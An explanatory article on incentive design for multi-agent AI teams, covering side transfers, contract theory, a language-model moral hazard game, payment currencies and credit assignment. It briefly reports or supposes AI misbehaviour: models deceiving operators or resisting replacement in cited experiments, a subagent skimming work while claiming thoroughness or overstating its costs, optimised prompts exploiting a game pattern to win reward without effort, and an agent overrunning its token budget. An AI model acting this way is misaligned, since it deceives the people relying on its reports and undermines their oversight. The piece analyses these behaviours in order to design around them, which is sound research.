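# Side transfers and incentive alignment among self-interested subagents in multi-agent AI teams

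## What is a side transfer between AI agents, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A side transfer moves part of one agent's reward to another on stated conditions, leaving their total reward unchanged. In a team of AI agents, the natural payer is the *coordinator*, which assigns subtasks and receives the reward for the team's result. It pays *subagents*, each of which carries out a subtask and acts to increase its own payoff. Side transfers are meant to address an old problem in economics, in which one party makes the effort to work carefully while another gets the benefit and often cannot tell careful work from careless work. The transfer gives part of the benefit to the party doing the work, in the hope of making the extra effort worthwhile.

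Economists call the study of such arrangements contract theory. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes the subject as the use of outcome-based payments to encourage effort, and lists online labour markets and emerging ecosystems of AI agents among its applications.

### How a coordinator delegates

Teams with a coordinator already exist as commercial products. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one, the Research feature in Claude. When a user submits a question, a lead agent plans the research and starts several subagents, which search in parallel. Each subagent summarizes its findings, and the lead agent combines the summaries into a report. The team found all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 by dividing the companies among subagents,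 while a single agent that searched one after another failed.

Effort in such a team consists of searches, tool calls and tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes, which its provider charges for). Anthropic found that multi-agent systems use about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Its engineers also found that agents are bad at judging how much effort a task needs, so they wrote rules into the prompts, such as using three to ten tool calls for simple fact-finding.

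Some failures in a team like this are not caused by incentives. Early versions of the lead agent gave such vague instructions that subagents duplicated each other's searches, and describing each subtask better fixed the problem. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) separates *coordination*, deciding who does what and in which order, from *cooperation*, giving each party a reason to do its part. Side transfers are a tool for cooperation, so paying subagents more would not have helped those that misunderstood their tasks.

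### Why the coordinator sees less than its subagents

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, focus on the incentive problem. In economics, a principal delegates a task and an agent carries it out. Rauba and colleagues define a delegated system in these terms. A principal splits a task and assigns the parts to subagents. Each subagent produces an answer from its own local context and any information it comes across. The principal observes the answers and combines them, for instance by a vote. They argue that the principal is bound to know less than its subagents because of how language models work.

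One reason is that each subagent has its own context window, the limited stretch of text a model can take into account at once, and what it reads there stays private unless it passes it on. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Subagents in the SDK*, presents this as an advantage. A subagent may explore dozens of files, but its intermediate tool calls and results stay in its own context, and only its final message returns to the coordinator. This keeps the coordinator's context uncluttered, but the coordinator does not know which files the subagent skipped. That limit is partly a design choice, since the same documentation shows developers how to identify a subagent's messages in the output stream, so a human can log what the coordinator does not see. A developer could also give the coordinator the full transcripts, but Rauba and colleagues point out that its own context window is finite,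 that models lose track of information in long inputs, and that having the coordinator read everything defeats much of the purpose of delegating.

Another reason is that nobody can read an agent's intentions from its weights, the numerical parameters set by training. Even when the weights are available, it is hard to work out what computation they perform, and Rauba and colleagues know of no technique by which one language model can inspect and interpret another's internal calculations.

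The last reason they give concerns reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. A coordinator sees only part of these traces or none at all. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought; a developer gets a summary or, by default on the newer models, an empty field. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and offers summaries on request, but it reports the exact number of reasoning tokens used. A coordinator built on that service could use this number as at least a crude measure of a subagent's effort, though it wouldn't show what the subagent thought about. Even a complete trace might mislead, since the reasoning a model writes down does not always match what produced its answer.

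Rauba and colleagues argue that better technology won't remove the limits on how fully AI systems can observe one another. They say that much of what a model knows sits in internal representations that resist interpretation, and that monitoring would use resources in any case. The point about resources seems stronger because it doesn't depend on how interpretability research turns out. Even a coordinator with perfect access would have to use tokens to monitor the other agents.

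This gap in knowledge does no harm if subagents want what the coordinator wants, because they then report truthfully. Rauba and colleagues therefore need a second condition, conflicting goals, for which their evidence is weaker in ordinary teams. They cite experiments in which models deceived their operators or resisted replacement, many of them in simulated settings built around a conflict of goals. These experiments show that conflicts can occur, but not that a subagent on a literature search will skimp on the work. Ownership is a more mundane source of conflict. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) observe in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that different companies may host the agents and each may look after its own interests. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen go further and adopt the working assumption that an AI agent's utility is the payment it receives minus its cost of doing the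 work. They concede that this partly conflates agents with the firms that sell them, and that AI agents' responsiveness to incentives is less clear than that of human workers.

Where both conditions hold, the problem takes one of two forms. A *hidden action*, which economists also call moral hazard, is a choice the payer cannot see, such as how much effort to make. For example, a subagent might skim two sources and write as though it had read twenty. *Hidden information*, which economists call adverse selection, is a fact only the subagent knows, such as its cost or ability. For example, a subagent that could do the job for 5 might tell the coordinator that it needs 10. In the textbook version, hidden information precedes the contract and hidden action follows it. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that a "contract" between language models is ill-defined and suggest treating a model's public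 deployment as the moment of signing. For a coordinator and its subagents, the moment when the coordinator assigns a subtask seems a more natural choice.

The gap between what the principal wanted and what it gets is called the agency loss, and Rauba and colleagues illustrate the remedy with a gold mine. The employer can see what the miner finds but not how hard the miner works, so pay can depend only on the find. A rich find is worth 2,000 and a poor one 500, and hard work raises the chance of a rich find from one in three to two in three. A miner on a fixed wage shirks, so the employer pays nothing and expects a profit of 1,000. A bonus of 100 for a rich find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the employer's expected profit, after the bonus, to about 1,433. If there were two miners, it would no longer be obvious whose work produced the gold.

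### A team of two

Suppose a coordinator has to deliver a report and assigns half of it to each of two subagents. Each subagent can make an effort, at a cost of 10, or make none, at no cost. The coordinator receives a reward equal to the value of the report, and the subagents receive nothing unless the coordinator passes some of it on. Rewards, costs and payments are all measured in the same unit.

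| Subagents making an effort | Expected value of the report | Total cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| One | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Both | 90 | 20 | 70 |

The values are averages, so a careless report may occasionally turn out well and a careful one badly. One subagent's effort adds 30 if the other is idle and 40 if the other is working, presumably because a solid half is worth more when the other half is also solid. Both gains far exceed the cost of 10, so the team does best when both work.

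An unpaid subagent still does nothing, because effort leaves it at −10 and idleness at 0, whatever its colleague does. Both stay idle, so the surplus is 20 when it could have been 70, an agency loss of 50. They stay idle because the benefit of each one's effort goes to someone else, not because they are malicious or confused about the task.

### Training rewards, subsidies and transfers

There are several ways to make effort worthwhile for a subagent, and the literature does not always distinguish them. They all look the same to the subagent. In the model of Ivanov and colleagues, its reward becomes r + b, where r is what it would have received anyway (here, minus its cost) and b is the addition. The methods differ in where b comes from.

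The extra reward may come from the developer during training. In reward shaping, developers adjust the reward function so that the behaviour they want scores higher. The developer of the two subagents could add 11 points to a subagent's training score whenever it makes an effort. This would leave nobody poorer, because the points exist only inside the training procedure. Ivanov and colleagues object that reward shaping leaves out the cost of the intervention and assumes central control over how every agent learns, which no one has when the agents belong to different owners.

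The payment b may instead come from a sponsor outside the team, as a subsidy. In Ivanov and colleagues' multi-agent experiment, two players collect coins on a grid, and an "external, benevolent principal" pays them to raise their joint welfare with as little payment as possible. It ends up paying just over 30 per cent of that welfare. These payments add to what the players hold, since they don't come out of the players' own earnings.

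In a side transfer, the payment b comes out of the payer's own reward. In Ivanov and colleagues' basic model with a single agent, for example, the principal keeps the value of the outcome minus what it pays. *Gifting*, a mechanism that lets learning agents reward one another directly, has two versions, which *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) compares. In the zero-sum version, the giver takes a penalty equal to its gift. In the budget version, the giver draws on a fixed allowance that refills every episode, so the gift is effectively a subsidy. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) states that in the zero-sum version, the changes that gifts make to all the agents' payoffs must sum to zero.

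Authors use the term "side payment" in more than one sense. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it by what the recipient gets, as an additional reward that a leader offers a follower for taking a given action in a given state. In *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023), the payments must balance at every state of the game, so if a player is compensated for holding a lever while another escapes, other players must fund that compensation.

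Only the side transfer is limited by what the coordinator has, whereas a developer can write any number into a training score and a sponsor can spend up to what the project is worth to it. The coordinator of the two subagents has at most 90 on average. It would have 20 if both stayed idle, so it will hand over no more than 70 to get both to work.

### The vocabulary of contracts

A contract needs something to depend on. *Output* is the result that payments can depend on because both payer and payee can verify it: the pass rate on a test suite that both can run is output, a subagent's assurance that it thought hard is not. Write b(o) for the payment when the output is o, and c(a) for the subagent's cost of taking action a. A payment rule is *incentive compatible* if the desired action, a*, is the subagent's best choice under it:

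E[b(o) | a*] − c(a*) ≥ E[b(o) | a] − c(a), for every action a open to the subagent,

where E stands for the average over the outputs the action may lead to. If a subagent can expect 12 when it makes an effort and 1 when it does not, effort leaves it with 2 and idleness with 1, and the rule is incentive compatible. The averages that count are those the subagent believes in, which is why *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) states the condition under the agent's own model of the world. Where there is hidden information the term covers honesty as well: in *Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort* (2021) an agent must find it best both to report its true cost and to take the prescribed action.

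The *participation condition*, or individual rationality, requires that each agent do at least as well inside the scheme as outside it. A subagent that could clear 3 on another job will turn down a contract that leaves it with 2. *Limited liability* means that a subagent's payment can be zero but not negative, so the coordinator may withhold the fee for a bad half of the report but may not impose a fine of 5. Under limited liability, a subagent that does nothing has no costs and cannot lose money. An incentive compatible rule leaves it at least as well off as doing nothing, so it will take part if its alternative outside the team is worth zero. *Bayesian Agency* (2021) secures participation in the same way, by assuming that every agent has some action with no cost.

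*Budget balance* requires payments to add up to exactly what the team earned. If the report brings in 50 and the two subagents get 6 each, the coordinator keeps 38. Rauba and colleagues require only that transfers sum to zero or less, which rules out a subsidy but lets money leave the team. A *budget breaker* is a party outside the productive team that absorbs the difference when payments do not add up to output, such as a sponsor who covers the missing 10 when contracts promise 100 on a report worth 90. A theorem by the economist Bengt Holmström shows that whether a budget breaker is available matters a great deal when only the joint result can be seen.

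The simplest contract in common use is the *share contract*, or linear contract, which pays a fixed fraction of the output's value. With a share of one tenth, a subagent receives 9 for a report worth 90 and 2 for a report worth 20. *Rent* is what a subagent receives beyond its cost because its action or information is hidden. The subagent above, which expects 12 for effort that costs it 10, earns a rent of 2 if the coordinator cannot see the effort and has no cheaper way to get it.

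### What the example leaves open

Whether the coordinator can get its two subagents to work depends on several things the table does not show. The coordinator may be able to observe each subagent's effort, each half of the report, or only the finished report. It needs to pay with something that counts toward a subagent's payoff, and it may or may not be able to charge a subagent for failure. Any of the agents, including the coordinator, might gain by lying about its costs, its ability or the quality of a result. It also matters whether the coordinator or the human who ordered the report decides on and makes the payments. If the coordinator does, it keeps whatever it does not pay out, so the arrangement that is best for it may not be the one that yields 70.

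## Do AI subagents respond to payment, and what can they be paid in?

A payment changes a subagent's behavior only if it counts toward something the subagent pursues. Suppose the coordinator of the two-subagent team offers each subagent 11 for an effort that costs 10. Subagents that weigh the payment against the cost will work, while those that don't value the payment will keep working or idling as before. Researchers disagree about which description fits AI agents, and the best experiment so far suggests that it depends on the model.

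### Do AI agents have a self-interest to appeal to?

The legal scholar Noam Kolt doubts that AI agents respond to payment. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) reviews the methods that economists and lawyers use to keep human agents loyal, and finds that incentives carry over badly to AI. Profit sharing and bonuses work on people because people want money. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that "robots don't necessarily care about money" and will maximize whatever their programmers tell them to. But Kolt says only that self-interest is "arguably" absent, and a footnote cites research on scheming and power-seeking models as evidence against this.

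Developers could perhaps build self-interest into AI agents, but Kolt thinks this might make alignment worse. An agent with its own finances has a reason to act against the user it works for. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who found it ironic that such programming would create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to solve. The same worry applies to a coordinator and its subagents. A subagent that cares about its fee will work carefully to earn it, but it may also exaggerate its costs to get a higher fee, which a subagent indifferent to money has no reason to do.

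Kolt also objects that incentives often address the wrong problem. They target motivation, which is the problem when a chief executive enriches himself at the shareholders' expense. But a bonus won't stop an AI customer service agent from misstating company policy when it meets an unfamiliar case, because that is a failure of competence.

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen take the opposite view, though they don't discuss Kolt. They advise people who work with AI to treat it as a strategic, rational player. They call this approach "future-proof" because they expect it to describe agents more accurately as models improve. The running example shows a reason to err in this direction. A coordinator that pays 11 each to two subagents that would have worked anyway spends 22 unnecessarily, but if it pays nothing to subagents that need paying, the team loses a surplus of 50.

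Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite a drop in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on complex engineering tasks as evidence that agents already behave this way. Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the drop to two design changes: the model now decided for itself how long to think, and its default effort setting was medium. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen read these changes as raising the provider's profit by making the agent more frugal. But this is a company trading quality against cost, not an agent reacting to a payment. The changes also made the agent respond faster, which users like, so profit may not have been the reason.

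The two sides partly agree. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen say that developers can program or train an agent's utility, and Kolt accepts that hardwiring self-interest may become feasible. They disagree about whether it's wise to rely on hardwired self-interest, and whether capable models will act on payoffs even if no one deliberately programs or trains them to.

### The Dialogue Moral Hazard Game

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a game to measure how language models react when effort costs one agent and benefits another. Each of two agents owns a case, which is a list of options with visible values. One option in each case is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which one. Play goes through three decisions:

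1. In the work stage, an agent either answers a question of its own for a reward of 0.35, or gives that up and pays a query cost, normally 0.10, to learn which option in its partner's case is unsafe.
2. In the note stage, an agent that has queried can post a warning on a shared board, without its name on it.
3. In the final stage, each agent picks an option from its own case. An agent that picks the best safe option earns 0.15, and if both do so, each earns a further 0.50.

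In the standard version, the most valuable option is always the unsafe one, so an agent that just takes the highest value chooses wrongly. The agents aren't told this. Each agent gets 0.55 if both query and use the warnings, and 0.35 if neither does. An agent that queries alone gets −0.10, while its partner gets 0.50. An agent that considered only its own payoff would query if it were more than 90 per cent sure that its partner would too.

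Five models played this version through their providers' interfaces. Pairs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in every episode, pairs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 77.8 per cent, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 in 22.2 per cent, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra in 20.0 per cent, and Anthropic's Fable 5 in none. These rates don't distinguish between pairs that failed because neither model queried, because a model didn't use a warning, or because a model wrote its answer in an invalid format.

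Malenfant therefore ran a second experiment to isolate the effect of payment. Here the partner follows a script, so that a query by the tested model always brings team success and failing to query always prevents it. The team reward is worth 1 to the pair. Malenfant varied the query cost, k, and the share of the team reward that goes to the tested model, α. A larger share for the tested model means a smaller one for its partner, with the total unchanged, so in form this is a side transfer. Querying earns the model α − k and answering its own question earns it 0.35, while the 0.15 for a correct final choice is the same either way. A model that goes by its own payoff should therefore query when

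α > 0.35 + k.

At a query cost of 0.10, for example, the model needs at least 45 per cent of the team reward to cover what it gives up by querying. The pair gains from the query at every cost tested, because even at the highest, 0.40, the model gives up 0.75 to produce a team reward of 1.

Each model made 3,015 decisions across 67 combinations of share and cost. At each of nine costs, Malenfant estimated the share at which a model began to query more than half the time and compared it with the predicted share.

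| Model | Average error of the predicted threshold | Queries when querying pays 0.05 less | Queries when querying pays 0.05 more | Queries in all decisions where querying pays less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 14.8% | 100.0% | 46.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | no threshold | 66.9% | 99.3% | 70.2% |
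| Fable 5 | no threshold | 99.8% | 100.0% | 97.9% |

Sol and Nemotron behaved almost exactly like the self-interested agents in a contract theory textbook. Neither ever queried in the 1,395 decisions where it would have lost by querying, although the team would have gained each time. Fable 5 queried in nearly all of those decisions, and Muse in most of them.

Fable and Muse read the payoffs correctly. Malenfant also gave each model 1,005 questions about which action paid more, and four of the five answered all of them correctly (Nemotron got 99.7 per cent). The models wrote a one-line reason next to each choice. Fable typically acknowledged that answering its own question paid 0.05 more, but wrote that it would not trade the other case's safety for so small a gain. Muse sometimes cited a duty to public safety. Malenfant warns that these reasons fit the behaviour but don't establish its cause.

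Opus 4.8 queried 14.8 per cent of the time when querying paid just 0.05 less than the alternative, but about 59 per cent of the time when it paid less still. The second figure comes from subtracting the near-threshold cases from the total. Malenfant interprets this as Opus mostly following the contract when the payoffs are close and more often putting safety first when the conflict is larger. Whatever the cause, a coordinator that raised its offer from far too little to slightly too little might have got less effort. This weakens the precautionary case for assuming self-interest, because paying an agent that would have helped anyway may make it help less.

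Fable 5's generosity also varied between experiments. In the full game, where its partner was another copy of itself instead of a script, it queried in only 26.7 per cent of cases at the standard cost. At a cost of 0.40, it never queried and took the local reward every time. The two experiments differ in several ways, so it's hard to say why its behaviour changed, but it may have mattered that the scripted partner was certain to do its part.

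### How far the result reaches

The models in these experiments weren't actually paid. Their payoffs were numbers in a prompt that also told them to pursue their private payoff. Sol's precise switching may therefore reflect good instruction-following rather than an interest in payoffs. This distinction matters less if a coordinator can write the same instruction into a subagent's prompt. But a coordinator that can count on its subagents to obey such an instruction could tell them to work hard instead of paying them.

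The prompt may have encouraged the exceptions too. It asked each model for a short reason that included checks of the payoffs and of safety or format, and the game is about warning a colleague of danger. A subagent deciding whether to read twenty sources or two isn't protecting a colleague from danger, so Fable might not work at a loss on a literature search as it did in the game. The test also comes from one preprint by a single researcher, and the model's partner in it is always reliable.

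Even so, it gives some reason to doubt both sides of the dispute. Kolt's claim that pay-for-performance cannot readily be applied to AI agents looks too strong for Sol and Nemotron, at least once they have been told to count the payment. The same two models support his fear about building in self-interest, because they stopped helping whenever their share fell short. The prediction that the rational model will fit better over time doesn't follow from growing ability alone, since all five models could work out which action paid more but disagreed about whether that should determine their choice. *From Social Brains to Agent Societies*, a blog post by sphelps, suggests that training models to be safer may make them more likely to ignore specific user commands, and Fable's refusal to follow the payoff it was given looks like an example.

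Chatbot users have long tried a simpler form of payment, promising a tip in the prompt. Kolt cites a 2024 test by Max Woolf of whether promising a tip makes ChatGPT write better. It's hard to learn much about payment from such experiments, whatever the result, because the user never hands over the tip and the model has no way to receive it. If the writing improves, the wording of the offer has changed the text, perhaps because offers of money accompany careful work in the model's training data. A coordinator that relied on this effect could promise a million as easily as 11, so the limit of 70 on what it can afford would not constrain its promises.

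Malenfant also reviews experiments in which models played economic games. Phelps and Russell (2025) told models to be cooperative, altruistic, competitive or selfish, and the models' donations and willingness to cooperate changed to match. This suggests that a language model's self-interest is partly a role it is given in its prompt. In an earlier shopping experiment by Phelps and Ranson (2023), models facing principals with competing aims sometimes followed the values from their training over the immediate user's preference.

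Kirshner, Pan and Wu (2025) come closest to the coordinator's situation because they let language models play the employer as well as the worker. The employer chose between incentive, trust and bonus contracts, and the worker then chose how much costly effort to make. In games of this kind, an employer using a trust contract usually pays up front and hopes for effort in return, while one using a bonus contract promises a reward it is free to withhold. According to Malenfant, the models preferred enforceable incentive contracts to arrangements based on trust, and more deliberation brought their behaviour closer to what game theory predicts. So a coordinator built on a language model might well choose to write contracts if given the option, although the models in this study played for points.

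Learning algorithms without a language model respond to payment more reliably. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) model an agent that secretly chooses which language model to run and how many tokens to use. They derive the principal's best share contract and the threshold share at which the agent switches models. They then test these predictions in a simulation based on real language models' scores on two benchmarks. Bandit algorithms, which try options and favour those that have earned the most reward, act as principal and agent, and both came close to the predicted behaviour. But a bandit algorithm is designed only to maximise reward, so this confirms the contract's arithmetic and leaves open whether a language model would respond the same way.

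*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes measuring agents' responsiveness to incentives before relying on it. The paper treats a contract as an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it, and proposes measuring elasticity, which is how much the agent's behaviour changes when the terms change. Malenfant's results allow a rough comparison. When the tested model's share rose from nothing to the whole team reward, the query rate rose by 100 percentage points for Sol, 99.5 for Nemotron, 32.6 for Opus, 23.1 for Muse and 4.7 for Fable. A coordinator that offered all five the same contract would get a lot of extra effort from Sol and Nemotron but almost none from Fable, which was already working without a share.

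### What the coordinator could pay with

A payment works as a side transfer only if the subagent values it and the coordinator owns it, can withhold it, and can credibly promise it. The obvious forms of payment each have trouble meeting at least one of these conditions.

| Currency | Does the subagent value it? | Does the coordinator own it? | Can the coordinator withhold it? | Is the promise credible? |
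|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward during training | It shapes later behaviour, whether or not the model "wants" it | No, the developer controls it | No, only the developer can | The subagent doesn't need to believe anything |
| Tokens and compute | Only if it has a use for them beyond the task | It has the use of a budget | Yes, between calls to the model | Yes, if software enforces it |
| Money in an account | Its owner does | Only if a human has given it funds | Yes | Only if something binds the coordinator to pay |
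| Future assignments | Only if it persists and the work leaves it a rent | It usually decides who gets them | Yes | Only if the relationship is likely to last |

**Reward during training** is the only one of these that works on a model whether or not the model understands it. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, so there is no promise to doubt. However, the developer controls the score, and once a subagent is at work with fixed weights, a coordinator has no means of adding to it. (Whether learning agents in one team should pass training reward to one another is a question about how to assign credit in joint training.)

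A prompt can be optimized against a score in much the same way, and Malenfant's results show that the score may reward exploiting a pattern in the game. GEPA repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions and keeps the versions that score higher. It raised Muse's success in the game from 22.2 to 100 per cent and cut its queries from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. The most valuable option was always the unsafe one, so the new instructions were to take the next most valuable. Success fell to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant removed this pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

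So the reward produced the intended result, but without the effort. Malenfant's alternative, CREDIT, rewards a query only if it improved the outcome compared with a replay without the query. Under CREDIT, Muse queried every time and succeeded in all three arrangements. A developer can run such replays during optimization, but a coordinator running them in the middle of a job would have to do the work several times.

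**Tokens and compute** look like a natural currency because every language model needs them and a coordinator already hands them out. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) sets out rules for allocating them. It opens with a research system in which two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000. To prevent this, it proposes a contract that states what a subagent receives and must deliver, which tools and how many tokens it may use, how long it may take, what counts as success, and when the job ends.

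The budgets a coordinator gives its subagents can't total more than its own budget. The coordinator first sets aside a reserve, typically 10 to 15 per cent, and divides the rest equally, in proportion to the estimated difficulty of each subtask, or by negotiation, with caps on what subagents can claim. If it has 100,000 tokens, reserves 10 per cent, and estimates that one of two subtasks is twice as hard as the other, a proportional split gives the subagents 60,000 and 30,000 tokens. Unused tokens go back into a shared pool.

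Because the budget is pooled, it limits a subagent's work but doesn't reward the subagent for using fewer tokens. Letting the subagent keep what it saves would be worse. The coordinator can't see whether the savings came from efficiency or from skimming the work, so it would reward both. If a subagent avoids effort only to keep the tokens that effort would use, the right to keep them creates the conflict of interest, and removing that right removes the reason to idle. The remaining risk is waste, since the subagent also has no reason to economize.

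Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen report experiments by Hamri and Talgam-Cohen that compared two ways of dividing a budget between tasks. In one, a language model chose the split directly. In the other, the model only estimated what quality each amount would produce, and a conventional algorithm chose the split. The second method preserved more of the quality possible with an unlimited budget, and its lead grew as budgets got tighter and projects harder.

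Software can control token use well but not perfectly, because it learns how many tokens a model call has used only after the call ends. It can therefore stop the next call but not the current one. In one of Ye and Tan's 50 trials with a team of three agents, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. Stating the limit in the prompt helps only partly, because models tend to overrun tight budgets. Extra tokens do make agents more competent. On 50 logic puzzles, a model answered 70 per cent correctly with no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit, and 86 per cent with moderate reasoning and a 90-second limit. When an agent fails because it lacks ability rather than motivation, as Kolt describes, a larger budget may therefore help where a bonus would not.

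**Money** is easy to transfer. Kolt mentions a framework from the payments company Stripe for transactions among AI agents. But the money has to go into an account that someone owns. If one company owns the coordinator and the subagents, the money never leaves the company. If a different company supplies the subagents, that company certainly values the fee, but the fee for one report won't change how an already trained model reads its sources. The fee can affect the work only through something the supplier has set up in advance, such as software that assigns better-paid jobs to a stronger model.

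Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe a contract, from work by Saig and colleagues, for a provider that routes a task to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o without the user seeing which. The contract pays $0.47 for a short answer that compares well with a reference answer and $0.03 for any long answer, unchecked. On these terms a provider that maximizes its fee minus its cost would choose GPT-4o, and the user does 14 per cent better than under the best simpler contract tested. The researchers computed this from existing data on how often each model gives long or good answers, so no provider has actually responded to the offer. The design is still a useful example because it pays the provider, which keeps accounts and chooses the model. Common ways of charging for AI, such as billing by the token, don't tie payment to whether the answer is good.

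The coordinator's promise is the weaker part, because a message offering 11 for a good half of the report is only text, and the coordinator may shut down when the job is finished. A supplier would be better protected if the money were held where the coordinator couldn't withdraw it and released by rule when the output passed an agreed test.

**Future assignments** cost the coordinator nothing today, and it can withhold them by choosing another subagent. But the threat of losing them works only if each job pays the subagent more than the work costs it, a surplus called a rent. Suppose each job pays a flat 12 and effort costs 10. A subagent that idles saves 10 now and loses a rent of 2 on every later job. Even if the coordinator always catches it, and the subagent values later jobs as much as the present one, it must expect at least five more jobs before idling stops being profitable.

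Most subagents today are short-lived. Ye and Tan point out that systems typically create a language model agent for one task and then discard it, so penalties can't be applied to the agent itself. Their framework halts an agent that breaks its limits and holds the coordinator's allocation responsible. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* is about agents that stay with a user for weeks, and it treats tenure, memory retention and reputation as terms of the contract. The designer decides whether an agent's identity continues, which affects how much weight the agent gives to the future. A short-lived subagent's supplier still has a future to protect, because it may lose business if its subagents become known for careless work.

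## Is a transfer needed when one developer trains the whole team?

A developer who trains the coordinator and both subagents doesn't have to take reward from one agent to give it to another, because the developer sets each agent's training reward. When both subagents work and the report is worth 90, the developer can credit all three agents with 90 each, even though this adds up to 180 more than the report is worth. Each subagent then does better by working, whether or not its partner works. If its partner works, it gets 90 − 10 = 80 for effort and 50 for idleness. If its partner is idle, it gets 40 for effort and 20 for idleness.

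This removes the conflict of interest, but the developer still has to work out which agent caused the result, so that training strengthens the right behaviour. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward, call this *credit assignment*. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) points out that in a team of language models, credit has to be divided among the agents and among the steps each one took.

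### What an equal reward teaches

Suppose that early in training each subagent works or idles at random. If only one of them works, the report is worth 50 and both receive 50, even though the other did nothing. Over many attempts the benefit of working does show, because a subagent averages 70 when it works and 35 when it doesn't. But in any single attempt its reward also depends on what its partner did, and with a hundred subagents, the choices of the other ninety-nine would hide most of the effect of its own.

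Common training methods for language models have the same weakness. They run several attempts at one task and reinforce whatever the agents did in attempts that scored above the average. If both subagents idle in three of four attempts and only one works in the fourth, the average score is 27.5. The fourth attempt scores 22.5 points above that, so training reinforces both the working subagent's effort and the other's idleness. If both had worked in the other three attempts, the average would have been 80, and training would have discouraged the effort of the subagent that worked alone in the fourth.

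A subagent can therefore become idle without any selfish aim. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes "lazy agents", which contribute little and rely on the others, as a persistent problem in older multi-agent learning and in teams of language models.

Sharing all rewards equally may not be the best way to get cooperation. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, gave learning agents a reward that mixed their own earnings, their team's average and the whole population's average, and varied the weights. In one of their games, agents must clean a river before apples will grow, but only picking apples earns a reward. Some populations whose agents kept some weight on their own or their team's earnings earned over 30 per cent more than populations rewarded only with the common average. The noise described above may be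 part of the reason, since an agent that receives everyone's average learns little about its own actions.

### The difference reward

One remedy is to reward each agent for the difference it made. If G is the value of the team's result, the *difference reward* of agent i is

D_i = G(all) − G(all without i).

In the running example, "without i" can mean that subagent i idles.

| Partner | Subagent | Equal team reward | Difference reward |
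|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Idle | 20 | 0 |
| Idle | Works | 50 | 30 |
| Works | Idle | 50 | 0 |
| Works | Works | 90 | 40 |

An idle subagent now always gets 0 and a working one gets at least 30, so one attempt is enough to tell working from idling. When both work, each gets 90 − 50 = 40.

The difference reward also aligns the subagent's interest with the team's, because the subtracted term doesn't depend on what subagent i does. Any change in its behaviour that raises D_i therefore raises G by the same amount. Wolpert and Tumer, who developed this approach around 2000, called a reward with this property *factored*. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* names their version the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees his town as it would have been without him. The subtraction helps learning by removing some of the noise that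 the other agents' activity adds to the reward, as *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* explains.

The developer has to decide what replaces the missing agent. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) notes that choosing a default action can be problematic, and describes an alternative that subtracts the average result over the actions the agent might have taken. A subagent that currently works half the time beside a working partner would have an average of 70, so it earns +20 for effort and −20 for idleness, which is still a gap of 40.

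The comparison is harder when agents act in turn, because later actions can depend on earlier ones. If one subagent had reported nothing, the coordinator might have sent another subagent, so deleting the report from the record doesn't recreate what would have happened. *COSAC* (2026) adapts the method to agents that act in turn by subtracting a baseline that depends only on the actions taken before the agent's own. The agent's credit therefore includes the effect of its choice on those who act later.

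### The Shapley value, and who would pay

The two difference rewards of 40 add up to 80, but the subagents' combined effort raised the report's value by only 70, from 20 to 90. The sum is too high because both rewards include the benefit of having both halves solid.

The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, avoids the double counting. It is the average amount a subagent's effort adds when the subagents start working one after the other, taken over all possible orders. Here the first to start adds 30 and the second adds 40. Each subagent is first in one order and second in the other, so each has a value of 35, and the two values add up to 70. Shapley values always add up to the total gain, because every order starts and ends at the same points, here 20 and 90.

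Exact Shapley values take more computation than difference rewards. For ten subagents, they require the team's result for all 1,024 combinations of who works and who idles, while difference rewards require only 11 results, one with everybody working and ten that each leave out one subagent.

In training, it does no harm that difference rewards fail to add up, since the developer can write 40 into both scores. It matters when someone has to pay. A coordinator that paid 40 to each subagent would keep 10 of the 90, although it would have had 20 by paying nothing and letting both idle. Paying the Shapley values would leave it with exactly 20, and no reason to bother. If the report were worth 90 with two careful halves and 20 otherwise, each difference reward would be 70, and the payments would come to 140 on a report worth 90. (Pivotal payments, which economists use to draw out honest reports,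 have a similar form.)

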